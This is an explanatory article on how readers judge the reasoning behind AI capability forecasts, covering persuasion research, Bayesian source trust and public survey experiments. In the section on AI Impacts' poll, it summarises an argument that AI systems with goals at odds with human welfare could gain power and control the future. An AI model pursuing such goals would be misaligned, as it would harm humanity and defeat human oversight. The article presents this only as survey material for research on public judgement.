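# How readers evaluate the reasoning behind AI capability forecasts

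## What a reader has to judge in an AI capability forecast

An AI capability forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some date, with or without a probability. People in the field use the word "timeline" for a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasts come from surveys of researchers, prediction markets, models that project trends in computing power, written scenarios, and AI companies. Governments, investors and people choosing a career read them, usually years before anyone can know whether they are right. Until then, these readers can judge a forecast only by its rationale, meaning the forecaster's written reasons, and by what they know about the forecaster.

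Psychologists have studied judgements of this kind for decades, but rarely using AI forecasts. Most of the experiments concern sport, finance, medicine or science communication, and for nearly every result it is unclear how far it applies to AI forecasts.

### The parts of a forecast

Suppose a columnist writes, "AI will do the work of a software engineer by 2029. Two years ago the best systems solved 30% of the problems on a standard coding test, and today they solve 75%." The columnist gives a capability, a measure, some data and a date, but no probability. The forecast also relies on an unstated inference from past progress to future progress.

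The columnist has not defined the capability, "the work of a software engineer". It could mean only writing code to a specification, or it could include finding out what the customer wants, maintaining a twenty-year-old system, and taking responsibility when it breaks. It is also unclear whether AI only has to be able to do the job or firms must have handed the job over. Choices like these can move a date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the field for the research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it). They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Changing how a question was framed shifted the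 answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions do not explain all disagreement.

A forecaster can fix an undefined term by operationalising the prediction, which means restating it so that anyone can check whether it came true. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that builds AI forecasting tools, advises question writers to decide what event counts and to name the document or announcement that would prove it. The columnist might then write: "By 31 December 2029, at least one of the ten largest American software companies will state in its annual report that AI systems wrote and approved more than half of its code changes without human review." This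 is clumsier and narrower than the original, but it could be proved wrong. Even experienced question writers make mistakes. FutureSearch estimates that curated platforms such as Metaculus, a forecasting website, have to annul roughly 8% of their questions because of ambiguity or other problems.

The columnist's measure is a coding test, so a reader has to judge how well it represents an engineer's job. Test problems are already written out and have a known right answer, unlike much of an engineer's work. Tests also become less useful over time. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top systems all score near the maximum. They also cite documented evidence that test questions have leaked into the material on which developers train their systems, which lets a system answer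 from memory.

The data consist of two test scores. A reader would want to know whether both come from the same version of the test, and who ran it. Even if the answers are reassuring, a straight line, an accelerating curve and a curve about to flatten all fit two points equally well.

The reader next has to judge the step from past data to the future. A straight line through the columnist's figures rises 22.5 percentage points a year and reaches 100% in a little over a year, long before 2029, so the forecast looks almost cautious. But the columnist has extrapolated both from past scores to future scores and from the test to the job, and no data support the second extrapolation. The columnist has also assumed that the unsolved quarter of the problems is no harder than the rest, and that money and computing power will keep flowing as they did. These assumptions may well be true, but the columnist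 doesn't state them, so readers who don't notice them can't dispute them.

Without a stated probability, "will" can mean 99% to one writer and 60% to another, and a columnist who turns out wrong can always say afterwards that the claim was only likely. Giving a single year also leaves out most of what a careful forecaster believes, which is a spread of probabilities, perhaps 10% by 2027, 50% by 2032 and 80% by 2045. It is also unclear whether "by 2029" includes 2029 itself.

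### Soundness, accuracy, credibility and persuasiveness

Readers who call a forecast "good" may mean that its reasoning is sound, or that the forecast is accurate, credible or persuasive. The reasoning is sound if the reasons are well founded and support the conclusion as strongly as the forecaster claims. The forecast is accurate if its probabilities match what happens. Its credibility is how believable a reader finds the claim or its source, whether or not the reasons justify that belief, and its persuasiveness is how much it changes the reader's own belief. Someone with the relevant knowledge can judge soundness today, but no one can judge accuracy until the forecast date. Credibility and persuasiveness depend on the reader as much as on the forecast.

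A well-reasoned forecast can be less accurate than a poorly reasoned one because the future is uncertain even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose today's evidence justifies a 30% chance for the columnist's claim. A careful forecaster says 30%, while the columnist is certain. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the careful forecaster scores 0.49 and the columnist scores a perfect 0. Over ten such claims, of which three come true, the columnist scores better on those three, but the careful forecaster has a much better average, 0.21 compared with 0.70.

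Bad reasoning can also produce a correct forecast when its errors cancel. A columnist who overrates today's systems because of their scores on the coding test, and underrates the speed of future progress, may predict the right year. A sound forecast can fail because of an event that no reasonable person would have included in the model, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

Readers of AI forecasts mostly lack the long track record they would need to tell a careful forecaster from a lucky one. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts, meaning those whose date has passed and whose outcome has been determined, among the field's main weaknesses. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments about catastrophic risks, notes that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously. Short-range questions can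 build a record sooner, but accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are only indirect evidence that the same forecaster will be right about 2040.

### Discrimination

Researchers can test whether readers notice weak reasoning by measuring discrimination, the gap between a reader's ratings of sound reasoning and of weak reasoning. Asking readers only how convincing they find a forecast is not enough, because a reader may rate everything highly.

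A prestigious label can raise readers' trust in a forecast while narrowing the gap between their ratings of sound and weak reasoning. In an invented example, readers rate two unlabeled rationales on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the sound one 5.0 and the weak one 3.5. Other readers see the same two texts under the name of a prestigious institute and give them 5.5 and 4.6. The label raises average trust from 4.25 to 5.05, but it shrinks the gap from 1.5 to 0.9 because it adds 0.5 to the sound rationale and 1.1 to the weak one. An experiment with only one text would show that prestige raises trust but would miss the smaller gap.

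The gap between ratings can shrink simply because a text that already scores near the top of the scale has little room to rise. The size of the gap also depends on how bad the experimenter made the weak version, so gaps from different experiments are hard to compare. Measuring the gap also requires someone to decide which version is weak.

### Two accounts of how people judge what they cannot check

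The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion takes two routes. On the central route, people think about the arguments and respond to their quality. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that spare them that effort, such as an expert's title. A source cue is a cue about who is speaking. A confident tone can have a similar effect, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Which route people take depends on whether they are motivated and able to think about the matter.

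In an early test, Chaiken (1980) varied the number of arguments in a message and the likability of the person delivering it. Readers with a stake in the issue responded to the number of arguments, and those without a stake responded to likability. This doesn't show that the first group weighed the arguments, because a reader can notice that a message has six arguments without weighing any of them. A reader can likewise notice that a long AI forecast has many numbered reasons without weighing them.

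In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university wanted recordings rated for broadcast quality. Each student then heard one recording, which argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half believed the change might come the following year, and so affect them; the rest believed it would come in ten years. Half heard that the recording drew on a report by a class at a local high school, and the other half that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor. The strong arguments relied on statistics, such as achievement scores at universities that had introduced such exams. The weak ones relied on opinion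 and anecdote; one said that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic post.

The table shows the students' average agreement with the proposal in standardised units, where zero is about the average of all participants. The last column is the difference between the averages for strong and weak arguments.

| When the exam would come | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
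|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Students who expected to take the exam responded to the arguments and hardly at all to the source. Students who would not have to take it found an anecdote from the Carnegie Commission more persuasive than statistics from a high school class.

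In the bottom half of the table, the gap is 0.15 with the Commission and 0.52 without it, but the experiment does not show that a prestigious name makes readers worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The statistical analysis found that involvement changed the weight of both the arguments and the source. It found no reliable effect of the source on the gap itself, though with about 18 students in each group it could easily have missed one. Petty and colleagues also measured agreement with a proposal, so their gap reflects how persuasive the arguments were, not how readers rated the reasoning. They chose the arguments by pretest, calling them "strong" if they had mostly prompted favourable thoughts and "weak" if they had mostly prompted objections. The students were therefore responding to a difference in quality that people like them had already noticed, whereas some flaws in AI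 forecasts take training in statistics to see.

In the same experiment, the correlation between recalling the arguments and agreeing with them was close to zero, so a reader who can recite a forecaster's case has not necessarily evaluated it. The students also judged the speaker partly by the speech. Those who heard strong arguments rated his qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. The Carnegie Commission's name made a smaller difference to the ratings, which averaged 6.8 with it and 5.7 without it.

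It is unclear how far this carries over to AI, because the topic was campus policy and later studies of involvement have been less consistent. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation on the question, describes the results of such studies as "somewhat unstable". Still, the researchers varied involvement by changing a date, and every AI timeline has a date. A forecast for 2029 falls within most readers' working lives and a forecast for 2075 does not, so one might expect people to look harder at the reasons behind near dates. But they also need to be able to judge those reasons, and few readers can tell whether a coding test predicts performance in a job as easily as a student can see that one friend's career is poor evidence for an exam.

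Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe how the theory has changed since 1981 in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In its current form, a source can be more than a shortcut that replaces thinking about the argument. Sometimes the source is itself evidence, as when the person advertising a beauty product has good skin. Learning that a source is credible after reading the argument can make readers more confident in what they already thought. When the message is ambiguous, a source's expertise can bias their thoughts about it. Having several sources for a claim can make people think about it longer, which makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. A famous name on a forecast may therefore lead readers to examine it less, examine it more, or interpret it in a biased way. The theory alone is not enough to predict which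 will happen with a given forecast.

The other main account comes from philosophy and cognitive science. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation, which run alongside comprehension even when there is no special reason to doubt. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still pay some attention to where others are going. Vigilance towards the source means judging whether the speaker is competent and benevolent, in the sense of wanting to share what is true. Both depend on topic and circumstances. A dealer who is an excellent guide to Japanese prints in general may be a poor guide to the print she is selling. Vigilance towards the content means checking whether the claim fits with what the listener already believes. If it clashes, the listener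 can dismiss the speaker, give up the old belief, or, when confident in both, think about which to revise.

Researchers disagree about whether people believe statements by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues taught volunteers supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. Volunteers who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that it makes no difference to anyone if a statement about Monishnas is false. They cite later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov that used statements whose falsity did have consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father". In those experiments, volunteers no longer accepted the statements automatically. Like the exam study, these results suggest that people check claims that matter to them.

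On this account, readers need something to check a forecast's content against. The columnist's claim about coding tests conflicts with very little that a layperson firmly believes, so the layperson mostly has to judge the source instead. Readers often have little to go on there either. Most of them know forecasters only by reputation, and Sperber and colleagues point out that reputations often spread simply because they have already spread, and can grow far beyond what anyone would have concluded from direct experience. Agreement among many people is a good reason to adopt a view only if they reached it independently, so five commentators who cite one survey amount to one survey. Sarma and colleagues take some comfort from surveys, markets and computing models all having moved towards earlier dates. That is reasonable to the extent that the researchers, traders and modellers are not taking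 their dates from one another, which is hard to establish from outside. Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions rather speculative, and their paper is a synthesis of other people's findings, so it is more useful as a list of what readers might attend to than as evidence of what they do attend to.

### When relying on the source is rational

Textbooks on critical thinking have often treated an appeal to authority as a fallacy. The mathematics of probability is kinder to it. Bayes' rule says how much a person should change a belief on receiving new evidence, and somebody's assertion is a piece of evidence like any other. What counts is how much likelier the person would be to make the assertion if it were true than if it were false:

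P(claim | assertion) = P(assertion | claim true) × P(claim) ÷ P(assertion)

Suppose a reader gives the columnist's claim a prior probability of 20%. A disinterested source would assert the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, this source would assert 180 of the 200 true ones and 240 of the 800 false ones, so a reader who hears the assertion should give the claim a probability of 180/420, or about 43%. Suppose instead that the source profits if people believe the claim, and would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. This source would assert 180 true claims and 640 false ones, so the reader should give the claim a probability of 180/820, or about 22%.

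An interested source may be sincere and well informed, yet would have made the same claim whether or not it was true. AI companies that raise money on the expectation of rapid progress are the obvious candidates. When such a source refuses to make the claim, the refusal is more informative than the claim would have been. With the same figures, it lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 11%.

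In practice readers do not know how reliable a source is. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to account for that doubt. The reader works out how likely the report would be from a reliable source and from an unreliable one, and weights each by the chance that the source is of that kind. The quality of the evidence and the reliability of the source then multiply rather than add, so there is a limit to how much a doubtful source can change a reasonable person's mind. A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Collins and colleagues describe, makes this easy to calculate. It assumes that a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. A reader who gives the claim a 20% chance of being true and the source a 60% chance of being reliable should raise the claim's chance to 50% when the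 source asserts it.

The reader should also trust the source less. In the same example, the probability that the source is reliable drops from 60% to 37.5%, because a coin-tosser is more likely than a truth-teller to assert something improbable. If the reader had initially thought the claim 70% likely, trust in the source would have risen to about 68%. Two sensible people can therefore read the same bold AI forecast and form opposite opinions of the forecaster without either having looked at the reasoning. Collins and colleagues found a similar pattern with everyday claims, such as a nurse recommending valium for a cough. Participants revised their view of a source according to how expected its claim was.

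Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and evidence as the rule requires. They asked 97 sixth-form students in Wales how convinced a listener should be by short dialogues. In one dialogue, a speaker called a drug safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both evidence and source affected the ratings, which were especially high when strong evidence came from a good source. The strength of the evidence therefore made more difference when the source was better, which is the reverse of the pattern in the invented ratings for the prestigious institute.

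The two patterns may reflect two ways a source can affect a reader's judgment. A source can make an argument's premises more credible, in which case a better source should widen the gap between strong and weak arguments. In the drug dialogue, the journal gives readers reason to trust the facts, whereas fifty experiments reported in a circular email may never have taken place, so there is less reason to prefer them to one. A prestigious label can also be a separate reason to believe the conclusion, perhaps because the institute knows more than it has written down. That can justify giving the forecast a higher probability, but not rating the written reasoning more highly, because the label doesn't change that reasoning. It therefore matters whether an experimenter asked readers to judge the forecast or the reasoning. Readers may be sensible to raise their belief in a weakly argued forecast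 because of its source, but they are making a mistake if they stop seeing that the argument is weak.

A reader who can check the reasons depends less on the source. Suppose an engineer examines the columnist's evidence and concludes that it is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If she previously gave the claim a 20% chance, she should now give it 50%, whether the text came from a columnist, an institute or a company. The author's endorsement is then further evidence only if the author knows something the text leaves out. Sperber and colleagues quote the philosopher Paul Grice on logical arguments: "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker.

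Most readers of AI forecasts can check only part of the reasoning. They may follow the arithmetic but not know whether the scores are genuine, or accept the scores but not know whether the test resembles the job. They have to rely on the source for whatever they cannot check. Even an engineer who can weigh every reason given cannot tell which results the author left out, and an author with a stake in the answer has more cause to leave some out.

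## Experiments that show the public AI forecasts and arguments

Researchers have run only a few experiments in which members of the public read forecasts or arguments about AI. These experiments varied the date in the forecast, the kind of risk it described, or whether it came with counterarguments, but apparently never the quality of the reasoning. The results therefore show how people react to such claims, but are only indirect evidence of how well people judge them.

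The studies also mix four outcomes: understanding a forecast, believing it, worrying about it and wanting the government to act on it. A nurse may understand the columnist's claim that AI will do the work of a software engineer by 2029 and think it's nonsense. An engineer close to retirement may believe it without worrying, while a younger engineer may believe it and worry but still oppose any limit on AI. People can also worry about things they think are unlikely, since even a 10% chance of losing a career is worth some worry. Understanding and belief are the most directly relevant to how well people judge forecasts, but several of the studies focus on worry and policy.

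### Near and distant dates for job loss

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a forecast matters in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a paper in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted job losses from "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no timeline. According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account by Menon's university, UC Merced, the experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in jobs ranging from software engineer and legal clerk to teacher and nurse. Readers therefore saw a date, a mention of experts and a rough cause, but apparently little reasoning to evaluate.

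Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation, and public money for retraining and AI research.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for any of the policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a forecast, taken together, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and UC Merced calls the rise in concern "modest". If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and comparing two of them would usually detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations or more. The experiment is therefore good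 evidence against a large effect of the forecast date, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

Press accounts disagree about how the shorter timelines affected people's worry about losing their jobs. One passage of UC Merced's account reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but a later passage reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one. Supporting that claim would require a direct comparison of those two groups. It would not be enough that the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group and the 2026 group did not, because the first difference could have narrowly passed the threshold for significance and the second narrowly missed it.

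Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, because readers have reason to trust a source less when it makes a claim they think very unlikely, and in March 2024 the end of 2026 was less than three years away. But Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible participants found the forecasts, so their explanation of the result is a guess.

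The guess about credibility works only if readers of the 2060 version accepted the general message, that AI can replace nurses and engineers, while paying little attention to the date. According to ScienceBlog, the worry in question was about losing a job within the next decade, and someone who believed the 2060 forecast should worry less about that than someone who believed the 2026 forecast.

Chance may be enough to explain the result. If all three forecasts raised worry by the same small amount, 0.1 standard deviations, each forecast group of 610 people would have about a 42% chance of differing significantly from the control group, also 610 people. In roughly a quarter of such experiments, exactly one of the three groups would differ, and it would be as likely to be the 2026 group as the 2060 group. Equal small effects would also fit the rise in concern that Menon and Zhang found when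 they pooled the groups.

People may instead put a threat out of mind when they can do nothing about it. A teacher who reads that AI will replace teachers in 2026 has no time to retrain, so she may report little worry even though she believes the forecast. Menon and Zhang could have told these explanations apart by asking each participant how likely the experts were to be right. If the credibility explanation is correct, readers of the 2026 forecast should mostly give it a low probability, and the few who believe it should be the most worried.

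The evidence on whether forecasts change people's beliefs is limited. UC Merced reports in one place that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when job losses would occur, and in another that participants predicted automation "somewhat sooner". Both could be true if the shift was small. The experiment is from early 2024, and people who have since used newer AI systems may react differently to shorter timelines.

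### Worry and support for policy

Menon and Zhang's participants became somewhat more concerned but did not want different policies. Zhang had published a similar result in 2022 in "No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences". But Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that telling American workers the probability of job loss in particular occupations changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred.

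The results may differ because Golin and Rauh's information was more specific. A legal clerk who reads the probability for legal clerks knows it applies to her, but if she reads that experts expect transformative AI by 2030, she has to work out what that means for her job. The two experiments also differed in their samples, dates and policy questions, so this explanation is untested.

People's earlier beliefs also affect how they respond to forecasts. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany for *The End of Work Feels Near*. A majority saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Participants who received scientific information about the likely effects of automation became less concerned, and their responses depended on what they had believed before.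 That makes sense, because a forecast that one job in ten will disappear is reassuring to someone who expected to see half disappear.

Menon and Zhang's averages may also have stayed flat because readers started with different expectations. A forecast of 2060 could reassure someone who had expected AI to take her job by 2030 and worry someone who had never considered the possibility. If both reactions were common, the average would hardly move even though many people had responded sensibly to the date. Researchers can check for this by asking people what they expect before and after they read the forecast, and seeing whether each person's answer moves towards it.

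*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms, which worried participants much more throughout. Headlines are too short to include a rationale, so the increase in concern cannot have been a response to one. The increase also doesn't show that participants thought catastrophe was more probable, because the headlines may only have brought the idea to mind.

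A theme can raise concern and still be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to mobilise the public on AI, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than mobilisation, so the two results don't conflict. Neither measure shows whether the audience found the reasoning sound.

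### How arguments and counterarguments change probabilities

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and her collaborator Nathan Young asked people for probabilities and gave them arguments. They surveyed about 570 Americans across four polls, 500 of them in the main poll. Grace (2024) describes the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. She calls it a "small and scrappy poll" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

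Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The question has no date and is about AI's effects on humanity rather than its capabilities, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how readers evaluate capability forecasts.

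AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains the arguments. The first premise of one is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Another premise is that developers will build or select these systems to be highly competent, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals. The conclusion is that AI systems will control the future in ways at odds with human interests. One listed counterargument is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have bad goals.

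In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said the argument was fairly compelling. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in about one in eighty such polls.

Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and probabilities went up overall. In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3% (probably percentage points), which is small compared with the average estimate of 24% and the median of 11%. The direction of the change is also uncertain. If the rounded percentages represent 100 people moving up and 75 moving down, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

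It can be sensible to lower one's estimate of AI risk after reading an argument for it if a counterargument comes with it. Someone who already knows the case for AI risk from films and newspapers learns little from reading it again, but the counterargument may be new to them. People may also have lowered their estimates simply because a counterargument existed, without considering whether it was good. One reader of Grace's post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument in future polls, which should raise the estimates again if people simply follow the last argument they read. However, Grace and Young compared successive polls rather than randomly assigning the counterarguments within one poll, so other differences between the polls may have contributed to the lower estimates.

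The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. These changes would look like persuasion to a researcher who compared only the first and second answers. People who used the buttons changed their answers about as often as those who typed. This surprised Grace because changing ranges takes a larger change of mind.

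The buttons also lowered people's answers before they had read anything. Young suggests that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low probabilities seem more acceptable. Poll results on how likely the public thinks an AI catastrophe is may therefore partly reflect the answer format. An experiment can still compare groups that use the same format if one group answers twice without reading an argument in between, but Grace and Young had no such group.

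### An irrelevant argument rated as highly as the real ones

One of the eleven texts was a control. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom for how much it raised their probability estimates.

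This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether readers can tell real arguments from irrelevant ones. On ratings alone, the real arguments and the irrelevant one barely differed. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise arguments as more compelling than random noise.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Every text, including the control, had an average rating between 2 and 3, and only about 45 people read each one. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the difference between two texts would have a standard error of about 0.25, so the music text could easily have come seventh with different participants. The word "compelling" is also ambiguous. A participant may have thought, correctly, that AI will contribute to music production and given the text a 4 for being true, without considering whether it was relevant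 to a threat to humanity.

The changes in probability matched the quality of the arguments somewhat better than the ratings did. The arguments that Grace and Young considered worst, such as one about AI systems being black boxes, were roughly the least effective at raising estimates. Participants may have been better at withholding belief from a poor argument than at giving it a low rating. But many individual answers were hard to make sense of. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their probability of catastrophe from 26% to 0%.

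The argument from expert opinion did worst, even though advocates often use it in public. The argument was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as the example. A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that this number may have pulled estimates down. The median estimate in the polls was 11%, so most participants would have learned that experts were less worried than they themselves were. Lowering an estimate for that reason is a reasonable use of expert opinion and doesn't show distrust of experts.

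### The missing experiment on sound and flawed reasoning

No published experiment appears to have varied the soundness of the reasoning in an AI forecast while keeping its conclusion the same. An unpublished one may exist. *Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, was scheduled to finish on 30 September 2026, and its design is being withheld so that participants cannot find out about it.

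*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a fairly similar experiment, but with experts rather than the public. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about a tenth of those he contacted, and randomly assigned each to one of four readings: an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid forecast of rapid AI progress; an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; or a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading.

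With about 28 people per reading, Field could have detected only large shifts in readers' beliefs. Even a larger sample would not have shown whether readers noticed weak reasoning, because the four texts differed in author, argument, subject and style. If Russell's excerpt changed more minds than Aschenbrenner's, the cause could be better reasoning, Russell's reputation as the author of a leading textbook, or a calmer tone.

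An experiment could answer the question by using pairs of forecasts with the same conclusion, length and style. Both texts in a pair might give a 60% chance that AI will do most of a software engineer's work by 2029. One would support this estimate well, while the other would have a single flaw in its reasoning. The table gives invented examples.

| Part of the reasoning | Sound version | Flawed version |
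|---|---|---|
| Data | Twelve scores over four years, all from the same version of the test | Two scores, from different versions of the test |
| Measure | The testers wrote new questions after the developer had trained the system | The questions and answers were online before the developer trained the system |
| Inference | In a trial at forty firms, the system completed 70% of the tasks that engineers gave it | The system solves 75% of test problems, so it can do 75% of an engineer's job |

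People trained in forecasting or statistics should decide in advance which text in each pair is flawed. A pretest on ordinary readers, like the one Petty and colleagues used, would leave out the flaws these readers miss, which matter most here. The experimenter should also use several forecasts so the result does not depend on one unusual text.

The experimenter would also vary each forecast's source and confidence, independently of whether its reasoning is sound. Half the readers would see the name of a well-known AI company or institute, and half would see no name. Half would read a confident version and half a hedged one. This gives eight versions of every forecast, and each reader would see one at random. Finding out whether a source's name changes readers' ability to notice a flaw requires a design of this kind, because polls on trust in AI companies can only show whether people like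 or distrust the source.

Each of the four outcomes needs its own question. Before reading, participants would estimate the probability that the predicted event will happen. Afterwards they would answer a few factual questions about the text, which test understanding better than asking whether they understood it. They would then estimate the probability again, rate how well the stated reasons support the conclusion, and finally answer questions about worry and policy. The experimenter should also ask participants to write what they think is wrong with the reasoning, if anything. Someone who dislikes a company may rate its forecast low without having seen the flaw, and the written answer would show this.

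The main result would be how much seeing a name changes the gap between readers' ratings of sound and flawed texts. Detecting such a change takes many more people than detecting a change in average trust. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a famous name shrinks the gap from 1.5 to 0.9. An experiment would need about 780 readers for an 80% chance of detecting this. If the gap shrank by only 0.3, it would need about 3,100, which is more than Menon and Zhang's whole sample. Showing each reader both versions would reduce these numbers, but two nearly identical texts side by side would draw attention to the flaw, and people seldom read forecasts that way.

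## Experiments on how confidently a forecast is expressed

A forecaster can state the same belief as a certainty, a probability, a range or a hesitant guess. Psychologists have tested how this choice affects credibility, mostly with predictions about sport and finance. None of the experiments below used an AI capability forecast, and the advisers in them usually gave a prediction with no rationale. The results therefore show how much people trust a forecaster, and only occasionally whether they can tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

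### The preference for an overconfident adviser

The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone tested the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts* (Stavrova and Evans, 2019) illustrates the comparison with one adviser who is 95% confident that a stock will rise and another who is only 75% confident.

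According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release that preceded the published paper, the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

Suppose both advisers were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. With the squared-error score described earlier, where lower is better, an adviser who said 75% every time would average 0.19 and one who said 95% every time would average 0.23. The students preferred the overconfident adviser, who was the worse forecaster. They also thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they believed the adviser had made more correct predictions, although both had made the same number.

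Taking confidence as a sign of knowledge is often sensible outside the laboratory. If two people are both well calibrated, the one who can say 95% knows more than the one who can only say 75%. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that when advisers choose their own level of confidence, the more confident ones are often more accurate, though the relationship can be weak. Price and Stone deliberately removed this relationship. It is hard to establish whether more confident AI forecasters are more accurate, because so few long-range forecasts have resolved.

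### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the event

"I'm not sure who will win" and "the home team has a 60% chance of winning" both express uncertainty, but only the first suggests that the speaker may not know much. A bookmaker can state a 60% chance with complete confidence.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 experiments with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. The predictions concerned stocks, sport and weather, according to a short LSJ news item, *confident advisers valued over certain ones*.

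Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

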